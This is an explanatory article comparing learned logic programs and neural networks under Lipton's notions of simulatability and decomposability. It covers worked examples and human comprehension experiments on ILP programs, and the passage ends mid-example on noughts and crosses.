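# Simulatability and decomposability: two senses of model transparency in logic programs and neural networks

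## How do a learned logic program and a neural network each reach an answer?

A machine learning model is transparent to the extent that a person can understand how it works. This is different from explaining an answer after the model has produced it. In 2016 the computer scientist Zachary Lipton pointed out that people use "transparent" for several different properties, including simulatability and decomposability. A model is simulatable if a person can take in the whole model and work out its output in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation.

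Logic programs and neural networks are useful for examining simulatability and decomposability because they have so little in common. A logic program is a set of if-then rules about named relations, while a neural network is an arrangement of simple arithmetic elements with adjustable numbers. Software can learn both kinds of model from examples, and both answer questions through steps that a person could in principle carry out on paper.

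### Deriving an answer from a logic program

A logic program is built from atoms. An atom is the name of a property or relation, called the predicate, followed in brackets by the things it applies to. For example, father(john,mary) means that John is the father of Mary, and its predicate is "father". A term that begins with a small letter, such as john, stands for one particular thing, while a capital letter, such as X, is a variable that can stand for anything. A clause is either a rule or a fact. A rule consists of a head, the symbol ":-" (read as "if"), and a body of conditions separated by commas (read as "and"). A fact has no conditions.

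*Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) illustrates a comprehension test for logic programs with a five-clause program. The test question is whether p(john,harry) holds.

| Clause | Reading |
|---|---|
| `p(X,Y) :- p1(X,Z), p1(Z,Y).` | p links X to Y if p1 links X to some Z, and p1 links that Z to Y |
| `p1(X,Y) :- father(X,Y).` | p1 links X to Y if X is the father of Y |
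| `p1(X,Y) :- mother(X,Y).` | p1 links X to Y if X is the mother of Y |
| `father(john,mary).` | John is the father of Mary |
| `mother(mary,harry).` | Mary is the mother of Harry |

The derivation works backwards from the question.

1. The question p(john,harry) matches the head p(X,Y), with john for X and harry for Y. The body of that rule now requires some Z for which p1(john,Z) and p1(Z,harry) both hold.
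2. To establish p1(john,Z), the father rule requires father(john,Z). The fact father(john,mary) fits, and it fixes Z as mary.
3. The remaining condition is therefore p1(mary,harry). The father rule would need father(mary,harry), which is not among the facts, so that attempt fails. The mother rule needs mother(mary,harry), which is.
4. Both conditions hold, so p(john,harry) is true.

The derivation doesn't depend on knowing that p means "grandparent" and p1 means "parent", though most readers will have noticed this. Every step would still work if we replaced "father" with q1 and "mother" with q2 throughout. Muggleton and colleagues gave some of the students in their trials programs with names like these.

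For the reverse question, p(harry,john), the rules require a fact in which Harry is somebody's father or mother. There is none, so the derivation stops. Logic programs usually treat anything they cannot derive as false, which is called the closed-world assumption, so the answer is no.

*Inductive Logic Programming At 30* (Cropper and Dumančić, 2020), an introduction to the field, describes logic programs as declarative, in that a rule states what must hold and swapping two of its conditions does not change its meaning. Prolog, the best-known language for writing them, is less purely declarative because it works through clauses in order and has commands that cut a search short. A reader therefore sometimes has to follow the execution to know what a Prolog program does.

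A rule may also be recursive, meaning that its body mentions its own head predicate. Cropper and Dumančić use the example of checking whether one point in a graph can be reached from another. A recursive program needs only two clauses to handle paths of any length. B is reachable from A if an edge leads from A to B, or if an edge leads from A to some C from which B is reachable. Without recursion, the program would need a separate clause for each path length. A short recursive program can therefore require a long derivation when the path is long.

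### Learning the program from examples

Nobody has to write the rules by hand. Inductive logic programming (ILP), which Stephen Muggleton founded as a field in 1991, is machine learning whose output is a logic program. The user supplies positive examples E⁺, negative examples E⁻ and background knowledge B, which consists of facts and predicates that the system may use. The system then looks for a set of clauses H, the hypothesis, that satisfies two conditions:

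- B ∪ H ⊨ e for every e in E⁺ (the background knowledge and the hypothesis together entail every positive example);
- B ∪ H ⊭ e for every e in E⁻ (together they entail no negative example).

Real data contain mislabelled examples, so most systems relax this and look for a hypothesis that covers as many positive and as few negative examples as possible.

*Inductive Logic Programming at Scale* (Cerna, 2026) sets a task small enough to check by eye. The background knowledge is eight facts about a family. Person a is the mother of b and c, and g is their father. Person b is the mother of d, and f is d's father. Person c is the father of h, and e is the mother of f. The positive examples state that a and g are both grandparents of d and of h. The one negative example states that a is not a grandparent of e. One solution has four rules, for the mother of a mother, the mother of a father, the father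 of a mother and the father of a father. In this family, each rule accounts for exactly one positive example. The rules also make e a grandparent of d, through f, although no example mentions that pair. The negative example excludes overly broad rules such as "X is a grandparent of Y if X is the mother of somebody", which would make a the grandparent of everyone, including e.

Finding the rules is a search problem. Without limits there are infinitely many candidate programs, so the user restricts their form, for instance by capping the number of variables, conditions or rules. Top-down systems start with a very general rule and add conditions to it, while bottom-up systems start with particular examples and generalise them. In both searches, one failed candidate can eliminate many others. If a rule fails to cover a positive example, every stricter version will also fail to cover it, and if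 a rule covers a negative example, every looser version will cover it too. *Inductive logic programming at 30* (Cropper, Dumančić and colleagues, 2021) describes Popper, a system that uses this principle. Popper generates a whole program, tests it on the examples, turns any failure into a constraint that removes related programs from the search, and repeats.

Metagol, another ILP system, learns rules by trying to prove the examples. The user gives it templates such as P(A,B) :- Q(A,C), R(C,B), in which P, Q and R are blanks for predicates. In Cropper and Dumančić's illustration, the first example is that Ann is a grandparent of Amelia. No known relation links the two directly, so a template with a single condition fails. The template above succeeds with "mother" for both Q and R, since Ann is the mother of Amy and Amy is the mother of Amelia. This gives Metagol its first rule. Continuing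 this way would produce the same four rules that solve Cerna's task.

Metagol looks for a program of one clause, then two, then three, and finds one with three clauses, so it does not return those four clauses. The program it finds is the one from the derivation of p(john,harry), without the two facts and with p renamed "grandparent" and p1 renamed "grandparent_1". Metagol created the second name, which occurs in neither the examples nor the background knowledge, by adding a number to the name of the relation it was learning.

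This step is called predicate invention. Here it reduces four clauses with twelve atoms to three clauses with seven, and ILP systems generally find small programs more easily than large ones. It can also make up for gaps in the background knowledge, which domain experts have traditionally written by hand. If they supply too little, the search space may contain no good program, but too much makes the space too large to search well. Predicate invention is difficult because the system has to determine when a new predicate is worth having, how many arguments it should take and whether to keep it. Most ILP systems do not attempt it, and Cropper and colleagues report that those that do mostly depend on user guidance, such as Metagol's templates.

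Invented predicates come with placeholder names. In *Predicate Renaming via Large Language Models*, Gentili, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) asked language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, to suggest readable replacements for names like "inv", with promising results on a set of hand-made rules. In *ADVENT*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) have a language model invent the predicates themselves. The model proposes names and definitions based on examples, Prolog runs the definitions on further examples, and the model uses the results to revise them. The researchers tested this on learning nine types of poker hand, which they disguised as descriptions of trains so that the models could not rely on knowledge of poker. An ILP system without predicate invention learned none of the nine when the cards had no fixed positions. With the language models' predicates, it found the correct rule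 in 80% of trials, averaged over seven models. The names in a learned program may now come from a person, a numbering scheme or a language model.

### Computing an answer with a neural network

A neural network is made of units. A unit multiplies each of its numerical inputs x₁, x₂, … by a weight and adds the results to a constant called the bias, which gives z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b. It then applies a fixed function f and outputs f(z). In the simplest case, f is a threshold function, and the unit outputs 1, or "fires", if the weighted sum of its inputs reaches a set value, and 0 otherwise. This value, the threshold, is the bias with its sign reversed. Units form layers, and each layer takes its inputs from the one before. The layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers.

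A neural network needs a hidden layer to compute some functions. According to *The XOR Problem*, a chapter of an online course, the simplest such function of on-off inputs is exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a single unit could compute XOR by firing when the weighted sum of its inputs is at least a threshold t. It must not fire when both inputs are 0, so t is greater than 0. It must fire when either input alone is 1, so the weights w₁ and w₂ are each at least t. But then w₁ + w₂ is at least 2t, which is greater than t, so the unit also fires when both inputs are 1, which contradicts the definition of XOR.

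Two hidden units solve the problem. The solution here comes from *Breaking Through*, a later chapter of the same course, with the thresholds rounded to whole numbers:

- h₁ fires if x₁ + x₂ is at least 1, so it detects that at least one input is on;
- h₂ fires if x₁ + x₂ is at least 2, so it detects that both are on;
- the output unit fires if h₁ − h₂ is at least 1.

| x₁ | x₂ | x₁ + x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | h₁ − h₂ | Output |
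|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The whole network consists of nine numbers, two weights and a threshold for each of three units. Other networks compute the same function. *Breaking Through* describes one in which the first hidden unit fires when at least one input is on, the second fires unless both inputs are on, and the output unit fires when both hidden units do. *Learning Internal Representations*, a classic chapter on training networks, uses a single hidden unit and also connects the inputs directly to the output unit. The hidden unit fires only when both inputs are on, and its weight of −2 then keeps the output unit below its threshold. Someone who saw only the inputs and outputs could not tell the three networks apart.

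A person chose all of these weights, but in practice weights come from training, usually by some form of gradient descent. Training starts from arbitrary weights, runs the network on examples and measures the error as a single number, the loss L. It then calculates how the loss would change if each weight rose slightly, and moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, replacing w with w − η·∂L/∂w, where η sets the step size. Suppose a unit outputs w times its input, with w = 0.2, an input of 1 and a correct answer of 1. If the loss is the squared error, it is 0.64 and its slope with respect to w is −1.6. With η = 0.1, the weight moves to 0.36 and the loss falls to about 0.41. Training repeats this step over many examples, updating every weight in the network at once.

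Threshold units do not suit this method because a small change in a weight usually leaves their output unchanged, so the slope is zero and gives no direction. Modern networks use graded units, whose output varies continuously with the weighted sum. Hidden layers were also hard to train, because the examples specify the network's output but not what each hidden unit should do. *Breaking Through* recounts that researchers in 1969 knew networks with hidden layers could compute XOR but had no broadly effective way to train them. Backpropagation, which calculates the slopes for all layers by working back from the output, appeared in Paul Werbos's doctoral thesis in 1974 and became widely known in 1986. Training now sets the weights of very large networks, including language models, which Gentili and colleagues report often have billions of parameters.

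An ILP system therefore outputs text. Some of the words in it, such as "father" and "mother", come from whoever wrote the background knowledge and keep their ordinary meaning. Others, such as p1, mean only what their clauses define. Training a neural network instead produces what Cropper and Dumančić call "a table of numbers", whose entries have no names. In the XOR network, a person chose the weights so that the hidden units would represent "at least one" and "both". If gradient descent had found the same nine numbers, a reader would have had to work out what the units represent.

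## What do simulatability and decomposability mean?

A reader with pencil and paper can run the nine-number XOR network without knowing what its hidden units represent. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, gave separate names to being able to run a model and knowing what its parts mean. Machine learning researchers often called models "interpretable" without defining the word, so Lipton sorted the meanings they seemed to have in mind into two groups. Transparency concerns how a model works, while post-hoc explanation concerns what else people can learn from it after training. Transparency can apply to the whole model (simulatability), to its individual parts (decomposability) or to the procedure that trained it (algorithmic transparency). The 2018 journal version keeps this taxonomy, with small changes of wording.

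Algorithmic transparency, the third kind of transparency Lipton describes, concerns the training process. For a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, mathematicians can prove that training will settle on a single solution, even for data nobody has seen yet. Lipton saw no comparable guarantee for deep networks, which have many hidden layers. Post-hoc explanations include sentences written by a second model, pictures that mark the pixels with the most influence on an answer, and lists of similar past cases. They can be useful without explaining how the model works. In one system that Lipton describes, one model plays a game and a second model, trained on human players' explanations, describes its strategy. These descriptions may sound plausible without matching what the first model does. Lipton adds that people have none of the three kinds of transparency,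 and that we may explain our decisions by a different process from the one that produced them. Transparency and post-hoc explanation overlap, because some post-hoc techniques try to find out what individual parameters do, which Lipton treats as a question of transparency.

### Simulatability

According to Lipton, a model is transparent in the strictest sense if a person can contemplate all of it at once. He then gives a more workable version, in which a person can take the input and the model's parameters and step through every calculation that leads to the prediction in reasonable time. The first version limits the model's size, while the second limits how long a person can take to work through the calculations.

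Lipton concedes that "reasonable" is subjective, but argues that human cognition is so limited that people's standards could differ by only several orders of magnitude. Suppose one person allows a minute and another allows a forty-hour working week. The week is 2,400 times as long, but still far too short for a network with a billion weights. At one multiplication a second, without a break, a single prediction would take more than 31 years. These two people would disagree about whether some medium-sized models are simulatable, but they would agree that the largest are not.

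Lipton suggests that simulatability may have two subtypes, one based on the size of the model and the other on the work required for one prediction, because a large model can require little work per prediction. His example is the decision tree, in which the answer to each question about the input determines the next question. If every question has two possible answers and every path has twenty questions, the tree contains 1,048,575 questions, but each prediction uses only twenty. Almost anybody could follow one path in a few minutes, even though nobody could take in the whole tree. Which subtype matters depends on the purpose. Following one path is enough to check one patient's result, but finding out whether the tree ever treats two groups of patients differently requires a view of the whole tree.

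A logic program can instead be small but take many steps to execute. For a path of 1,000 edges, the two-clause program for reachability in a graph uses its recursive clause 999 times and its other clause once, not counting dead ends. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, later drew a similar distinction for learned logic programs, setting one limit on a program's complexity and another on the mental effort of executing it. For linear models and networks like the XOR example, the work grows with the model's size because every prediction uses every weight.

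### Decomposability

Lipton illustrates decomposability with parts of models that have an intuitive explanation. A question in a decision tree might pick out patients whose diastolic blood pressure is above 150. A weight in a linear model might represent how strongly one input is associated with the answer.

Lipton links this idea to "intelligibility", a term that Yin Lou and colleagues used in 2012. They studied additive models, which pass each input through a function of its own and base the prediction on the sum:

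f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Each function depends on a single input, so a person can draw it as a curve. For example, a reader can see how the total rises or falls with age by looking only at the age curve.

The inputs must also be meaningful. A rule that tests whether "v17" is above 0.4 has no intuitive explanation for a reader who does not know what v17 measures. Lipton points out that this requirement disqualifies some models with anonymous inputs and some with heavily engineered inputs, which specialists build by transforming and combining the original data.

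Even when the inputs are meaningful, Lipton warns against taking the weights at face value. For example, in a linear model that predicts a person's risk of catching flu, the weight on vaccination might be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes indicators of old age, infancy or immunodeficiency.

| Age group | Vaccinated people | Of whom caught flu | Unvaccinated people | Of whom caught flu |
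|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 or over | 900 | 180 (20%) | 100 | 25 (25%) |
| Under 65 | 100 | 5 (5%) | 900 | 90 (10%) |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 185 (18.5%) | 1,000 | 115 (11.5%) |

If vaccination is the only input, the best-fitting linear model starts at 11.5% and adds 7 percentage points for a vaccinated person. If the model also includes age group, it starts at 10%, adds 15 points for someone aged 65 or over and subtracts 5 points for a vaccinated person. The vaccination weight changes sign even though the people and the vaccine are the same. In the first model, it mostly reflects that older people are more likely both to get vaccinated and to catch flu. Once age is included, it is the difference between vaccinated and unvaccinated people in the same age group.

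Both weights are correct, but explaining either one requires mentioning which other inputs the model includes, so a reader can't get the explanation from the weight alone. Simulatability doesn't prevent readers from misinterpreting a weight. They can work out either model's prediction in seconds and still wrongly conclude from the +7 that the vaccine causes flu.

### Why no class of model is transparent by nature

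Lipton argues that transparency depends on the particular model, not its class. A linear model with very many inputs, an unwieldy list of rules or a deep decision tree could each be less transparent than a fairly compact neural network, although researchers often describe linear models and rule-based systems as interpretable and deep networks as opaque.

Lipton gives no worked example, but the XOR network can be extended to provide one. Suppose there are ten on-off inputs and the correct output is 1 when an odd number of them are on. A flat list of if-then rules, each describing a combination of inputs that gives 1, needs 512 rules. Each rule needs ten conditions, because changing any one input changes the answer. A network needs only ten hidden units. The first fires if at least one input is on, the second if at least two are on, and so on up to ten. The output unit adds the odd-numbered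 hidden units, subtracts the even-numbered ones and fires if the result is at least 1. If seven inputs are on, the first seven hidden units fire, and 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + 1 is 1. The network has 121 weights and thresholds, which all follow a simple pattern, and a person can grasp it more easily than the 512 rules. This comparison applies only to flat lists, since a logic program with a recursive rule could work through the inputs one by one and would also be short.

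On decomposability, Lipton argues that deep networks tend to work on raw or lightly processed data, so their inputs at least mean something to a reader. A linear model often needs heavily engineered inputs to match a network's accuracy. He cites his own work with David Kale and Randall Wetzel on medical records, in which linear models could approach the performance of neural networks only by giving up decomposability. He concludes that the choice between linear and deep models is often a trade-off between algorithmic transparency, where linear models do better, and decomposability. This argument is less convincing than the one about simulatability. It shows that a network's inputs can be more meaningful, but Lipton's definition also requires an explanation of every parameter and calculation, which meaningful inputs don't provide.

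Lipton's practical advice still holds despite this objection. Anyone who calls a model interpretable should say which sense they mean, and if they mean a form of transparency, they should show directly that the model has it.

### Four models that separate the two notions

If either property guaranteed the other, at least one combination of the two could not occur. Under Lipton's definitions, all four do.

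A short list of medical rules is both simulatable and decomposable. *Interpretable machine learning* (Murdoch et al., 2019) reproduces such a list, which predicts the risk of stroke within a year for people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. A learning method produced the list from the records of 12,586 patients. The reader goes down the list and stops at the first line that fits the patient.

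| Line | Patient | Risk of stroke |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Paralysed on one side of the body and over 60 | 58.9% |
| 2 | Has a disorder of the brain's blood vessels | 47.8% |
| 3 | Has had a transient ischaemic attack ("mini-stroke") | 23.8% |
| 4 | Has a blocked or narrowed carotid artery, without tissue death | 15.8% |
| 5 | Has an altered state of consciousness and is over 60 | 16.0% |
| 6 | Aged 70 or under | 4.6% |
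| 7 | Anyone else | 8.7% |

A 72-year-old who has had a mini-stroke has a predicted risk of 23.8% if neither of the first two lines applies. Every condition is a medical term or an age, and every percentage is an estimated risk. However, the order of the lines matters. Line 6 gives a risk of 4.6% only for people to whom none of the first five lines applies. A 65-year-old with one-sided paralysis is also under 70, but has a predicted risk of 58.9% because an earlier line applies.

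A large additive model is decomposable without being simulatable. Murdoch and colleagues describe one that predicts a pneumonia patient's risk of dying within 60 days. It was built from a dataset of 14,199 patients and has 46 inputs, including age, heart rate and laboratory results. It has a curve for each input and terms for pairs of inputs, which a person can read as heat maps. Nobody can hold all of this in mind at once. Given enough time, a person could perhaps read off every value and add them up, so the model is borderline on the subtype of simulatability that concerns calculation. With 10,000 inputs, it would clearly fail on both subtypes, but each curve would be as readable as before.

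The researchers who built the pneumonia model read its terms separately and found one that lowered the predicted risk of death for patients with asthma. These patients are actually at higher risk, but those in the hospitals' records had received aggressive treatment that reduced their death rate. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit first would have given patients with asthma lower priority. The researchers could spot the problem by inspecting this one term, without simulating the model. To explain it, they needed information about the patients' treatment that was not in the model.

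A small model can also be simulatable but not decomposable if its inputs are unexplained. Suppose a lender calculates 3a − 2b + 1 and approves an application if the result is above zero. An applicant with a = 2 and b = 3 scores 1, so the lender approves. Anyone can check this in their head without knowing what a and b measure. Muggleton and colleagues similarly gave students family-tree programs whose relations had names like q1 and q2. If the lender reveals that a is years at the current address and b is the number of missed payments, the formula becomes decomposable, although the calculation stays the same.

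A language model with billions of weights is not simulatable and does not appear to be decomposable. A linear model with 100,000 heavily engineered inputs also lacks both properties, so the problem is not unique to neural networks.

The lender's formula counts as simulatable only if simulating means carrying out the calculations, as it does for Lipton. Murdoch and colleagues also require that the intended reader be able to "internally simulate and reason about" the model's entire decision-making process. They call this a very strong constraint, which models can generally meet only when they have few inputs and the underlying relationship is simple. Someone probably could not reason about a lending decision without knowing what a and b are, so this definition of simulatability includes some of what Lipton calls decomposability.

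### How later authors changed the terms

In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a survey of about 400 works, Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019) define the three notions as nested levels, so that every simulatable model is also decomposable and every decomposable model is also algorithmically transparent. A decomposable model is also simulatable if it is self-contained enough for a person to think about as a whole. Under these definitions, the lender's formula cannot be simulatable, however easy the arithmetic is, because its unexplained inputs keep it from being decomposable.

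The nesting fits some models well, such as rule-based systems. A small one is simulatable, but as it grows, people have to break it into chunks to analyse it, and eventually they need mathematical tools. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues accordingly exclude systems with too many rules from simulatability, even if the rules are simple, and include a single perceptron, which is one threshold unit. But their overview marks multi-layer neural networks as failing at all three levels regardless of size, although Lipton had warned against judging a whole class of models in this way. The XOR network has more than one layer, yet a person can work out everything it does with a four-row table.

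They also tightened the definition of decomposability by requiring that a person can understand every part without additional tools, a condition Lipton did not set. This requirement matters a great deal for neural networks, because researchers rely on software to study what the units of a large network represent.

Judging transparency by model class is still common. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) compared sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets and gave each method one of Lipton's three terms as its main kind of interpretability. They labelled linear and additive models decomposable. They labelled decision trees simulatable, along with symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data. They labelled a method algorithmically transparent if it classifies a new case by its most similar past cases. Since the labels attach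 to methods, even the tree with a million questions would count as simulatable. Because there is no accepted objective measure of interpretability, Billa and colleagues used stand-ins such as the size of a tree.

Fan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *On Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks*, describe simulatability as an understanding of the entire model, ideally within a unified theoretical framework, rather than as an ability to calculate its outputs. Their example is a radial basis function network, in which each hidden unit responds according to how far the input is from a particular point. Mathematicians have shown that a class of these networks solves the known problem of finding a function that fits the data closely while a penalty discourages needless complexity. Someone who knows this result knows what kind of function the network computes before working out any outputs.

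This kind of understanding differs from the one Lipton describes. A radial basis function network with a million units would satisfy the theory as well as a small one, but nobody could calculate the larger network's output by hand. A person can also calculate the output of a small network for which no theory exists. Fan and colleagues also say that simpler models are more simulatable, which is closer to Lipton's meaning, but they call linear models totally understandable without Lipton's condition about the number of inputs.

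Their account of decomposability shifts the emphasis from meaning to function. They describe it as understanding a network through its neurons, layers and blocks, as engineers divide a complicated system into modules with known jobs. Murdoch and colleagues replace decomposability with the weaker requirement of modularity. A model is modular if a meaningful portion of its prediction-making process can be interpreted independently, whereas Lipton's definition covers every part. A network with one readable component among thousands of unreadable ones could count as somewhat modular. Murdoch and colleagues treat the meaning of the inputs separately, under feature engineering. Their example is a system for detecting clouds in Arctic satellite images, which worked well with three simple inputs that its designers had developed with climate scientists.

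*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) made the most influential change for experiments by proposing ways to test explanations on people. In forward simulation, participants receive an explanation and an input, and must give the output that the model would produce, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, they also see the model's output and must say what would have to change for the model to give a different one. These tests produce a score, which Lipton's definition does not. But participants may never see the model's parameters, and they can reach the right answer in any way, including by a rule of thumb.

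The score therefore depends heavily on how researchers set up the test. Suppose a model correctly identifies the animal in 95 of 100 photographs. A participant who ignores the explanation and names each animal correctly will match the model 95 times. One remedy, described in *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), is to balance the photographs so that the model is right about half of them and wrong about the other half. The same participant would then match the model only half the time. The paper also lists three earlier studies that tested participants on the same items used to explain the model, so participants could have succeeded by memory. It concludes that the field seriously needs an agreed procedure.

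Forward simulation remains a common stand-in for understanding. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) used as its main measure the share of 20 test cases in which a participant correctly predicted an AI system's decision from an explanation. The paper notes that forward simulation targets the ability to predict, which is only one of several abilities that make up understanding. A participant's score does not establish that they could carry out the model's calculations or that they know what its parts mean.

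### Applying the two notions to ILP and deep learning

In *Safety Properties of Inductive Logic Programming*, a paper for a February 2021 AI safety workshop, Leech, Schoots and Skalse (2020) used Lipton's notions of simulatability and decomposability to compare ILP with deep learning. They concluded that ILP is more transparent because it outputs programs in an explicit, high-level language that a user can read. In their view, a learned program therefore usually needs no separate explanation, whereas explaining deep networks after training has become a large field of research.

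They argue that logic programs are decomposable because every predicate supplied by a person has an intuitive explanation. They acknowledge that invented predicates may be counter-intuitive, but count them as decomposable because they still consist of clauses, which stretches Lipton's definition. The invented predicate in the grandparent program is easy to explain intuitively, since its two clauses amount to "father or mother". But an invented predicate that combines several unrelated conditions would have an equally exact definition and might still mean nothing to a reader. A definition is therefore enough for decomposability only if a reader just has to be able to trace each part back to known predicates.

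For simulatability, Leech and colleagues rely on a small study, which they say had 16 participants. It found that people with access to a learned program could simulate a concept they had been unable to infer themselves, although complexity made this harder. The description fits the work of Muggleton and colleagues, but the 16 participants were Imperial College London students in a pilot, who received the programs from the start. The trial that asked people to infer the rule from examples had 43 participants at the University of Osnabrück, 22 of whom had to attempt the inference before they saw the program. The evidence base is therefore somewhat larger than Leech and colleagues suggest, but it covers only logic programs, so it cannot measure how much easier they are to simulate than neural networks.

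It also comes closer to Lipton's idea of simulatability than most simulation tests, because the students were given the program itself instead of an explanation of it. They could have stepped through the clauses, as Lipton requires. But the trial used a fictitious chemistry problem with two kinds of reaction, and the program's four clauses together amount to "any two reactions in a row". A student who noticed this could have answered from the list of observed reactions without working through each clause.

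Leech and colleagues extend the comparison to learning. Each step of an ILP system is symbolic, such as dropping a condition from a rule, so a user could in principle follow the program as it develops and trace it back to particular examples. They concede that following thousands of steps is impractical, and consider the weight updates in a neural network uninterpretable. Lipton's account of algorithmic transparency instead emphasises guarantees about the outcome of training. An ILP system can be easy to follow at each step without being guaranteed to find a solution, and Leech and colleagues note that some ILP algorithms miss solutions that exist.

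The transparency benefits of ILP are also limited to data that are already symbolic, such as a family tree. Leech and colleagues doubt that rules are enough for most of the concepts people use, which seem to depend on continuous features and similarity to examples.

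## Can people apply a learned logic program correctly?

A person can read every clause of a learned program and still apply it wrongly. Only experiments can show how often this happens, and ILP researchers have run a series of them since 2016. Their aim comes from a 1988 proposal by Donald Michie, a machine learning pioneer, to judge learning systems by what they can teach people as well as by how accurately they predict.

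### Michie's criteria and a measure of comprehension

A system meets Michie's weak criterion if its predictions improve with more data. The strong criterion also requires it to state what it has learned in symbolic form, such as a set of rules. The ultra-strong criterion further requires it to teach people what it has learned, so that they do better than people who have studied only the data. According to Muggleton and colleagues, most modern machine learning meets the weak criterion, while the strong criterion still matters within ILP. They knew of no earlier attempt to show that any system met the ultra-strong criterion, mainly because there was no practical way to measure whether people understand a symbolic rule.

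They based their measure on school comprehension tests, in which children answer questions about a passage of text. The comprehensibility of a program P for a population S, written C(S, P), is the average accuracy with which people from S can use P to classify new, randomly chosen cases "after brief study and without further sight". If five people each answer seven questions about a program and get 7, 6, 6, 5 and 4 right, they have answered 28 of 35 correctly, so the program's comprehensibility for this group is 0.8. The same program might score 0.3 with another group, because the measure depends on the readers as well as the program.

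A test of the ultra-strong criterion compares two such scores, one from people who studied a set of examples and one from people who studied the program that a learning system produced from those examples. The system passes if the second score is higher. It can therefore fail even when everyone understands the program, if the examples are so easy that people need no help.

The words "without further sight" suggest that readers must put the program away before they answer. Participants in the paper's first experiment, on predicate names, did not have to do this. The website showed them the program and the facts on one page and repeated both on the next, beside the first question. Muggleton and colleagues write that they presented the rules the same way in the second experiment, on chemistry, but they do not specify whether the rules stayed on the screen. Their definitions of the two scores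 in the ultra-strong comparison omit "without further sight".

If readers can see the program, their score mostly reflects whether they can carry it out, which is close to Lipton's idea of simulatability. If the program is hidden, the score also depends on memory, and a wrong answer may come from a forgotten clause. The difference grows with the size of the program. Almost anybody could follow one path through the million-question decision tree with the text in hand, but nobody could from memory. So scores from a visible program are good evidence about simulation, but they probably overstate comprehensibility as the paper defines it.

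### The chemistry experiment

The test of the ultra-strong criterion used the fictitious chemistry problem whose rules amount to "any two reactions in a row". The problem was a disguised family tree, in which two-letter codes replaced people's names and the two kinds of reaction stood for motherhood and fatherhood. The relation to be learned, "exothermic", corresponded to "grandparent". The disguise mattered because students who recognised the grandparent relation would not have needed the rules. Metagol learned four rules for "exothermic" from a handful of positive and negative examples.

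The 43 participants were undergraduates in cognitive science with a good background in logic and Prolog. Muggleton and colleagues assigned 22 of them to look at the examples, try to write down the rule themselves in Prolog or plain language, and take a test. These students then saw Metagol's rules and took a second test of the same form. The other 21 did an unrelated task first, to even out time and effort, and then saw the rules and took the test. Each test had five questions about whether the relation held between two given items and two about which items it held for.

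Only one of the 22 students found the correct rule. Nine did not write one, and the other twelve wrote incorrect rules, often because they excluded some positive examples or admitted some negative ones. Muggleton and colleagues omitted the successful student, who had full marks on both tests, from the scores.

| Students | What they had seen | Mean score out of 7 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 who looked for the rule, first test | Examples only | 1.76 | 25% |
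| The same 21, second test | Examples, then the learned rules | 5.24 | 75% |
| 21 who did not look for the rule | The learned rules at once | 4.33 | 62% |

The rise from 1.76 to 5.24 was statistically significant (p < 0.001). Practice on the first test cannot explain most of it, since students without that practice still averaged 4.33. The difference between 5.24 and 4.33 was not significant (p = 0.119), so it does not show that looking for a rule first helps people use it. Metagol met the ultra-strong criterion for these students and this problem.

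The students' starting score, from the examples, is harder to interpret because it is below the 2.5 they would average by guessing at random on the five yes-or-no questions. Many of them probably gave no answer or said they did not know, which was an option in the experiment on predicate names. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from students being more willing to answer. Both groups that had seen the rules still scored well above 2.5.

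The final scores also fell short of full simulation. The program had four short clauses, and the students had studied the language it was written in, yet they got between a quarter and two fifths of the questions wrong. The standard deviations were about two questions, so some students must have applied the program almost perfectly while others struggled, and the mean scores don't show how many could simulate it.

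Time does not seem to have been the obstacle. In the experiment on predicate names, students took about five minutes to answer the questions on their first program and name its relations, a reasonable time by almost any standard. The hardest of the four programs was "ancestor", which is short but recursive. Students did better on "great-grandparent", although one version of it had twice as many clauses. A measure of difficulty must therefore account for the work of executing a program as well as its length.

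### Two programs for the same game

Ai and colleagues built both kinds of difficulty into a theory and tested it with noughts and crosses. They compared programs from two ILP systems derived from Metagol, MIGO and MIPlain. Each system learned to recognise a move that guarantees a win in one, two or three moves. Both learned the same rule for an immediate win, which is to make a move that completes a line, but their rules for a win in two moves differ. In the table, A and B are board positions, and C is a position after a further move. The table has simplified names, with "safe" and "fork" replacing the systems' placeholder names for predicates they invented, and "pairs" standing for the number of pairs.

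| System | Clause | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| MIGO | `win2(A,B) :- safe(A,B), not(safe(B,C)).` | The move from A to B is safe, and the opponent has no safe reply |
| MIGO | `safe(A,B) :- move(A,B), not(win1(B,C)).` | A move is safe if it gives the other player no immediate win |
| MIPlain | `win2(A,B) :- move(A,B), fork(B).` | Move from A to a position B that passes the test in the next clause |
| MIPlain | `fork(A) :- pairs(A,x,2), pairs(A,o,0).` | X has exactly two pairs and O has none |

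A pair is two marks of the same player in a line whose third square is empty. Suppose X has the top-left and bottom-right corners, O has the centre and the bottom-left corner, and X now takes the top-right corner:

```
X . X
. O .
O . X
```

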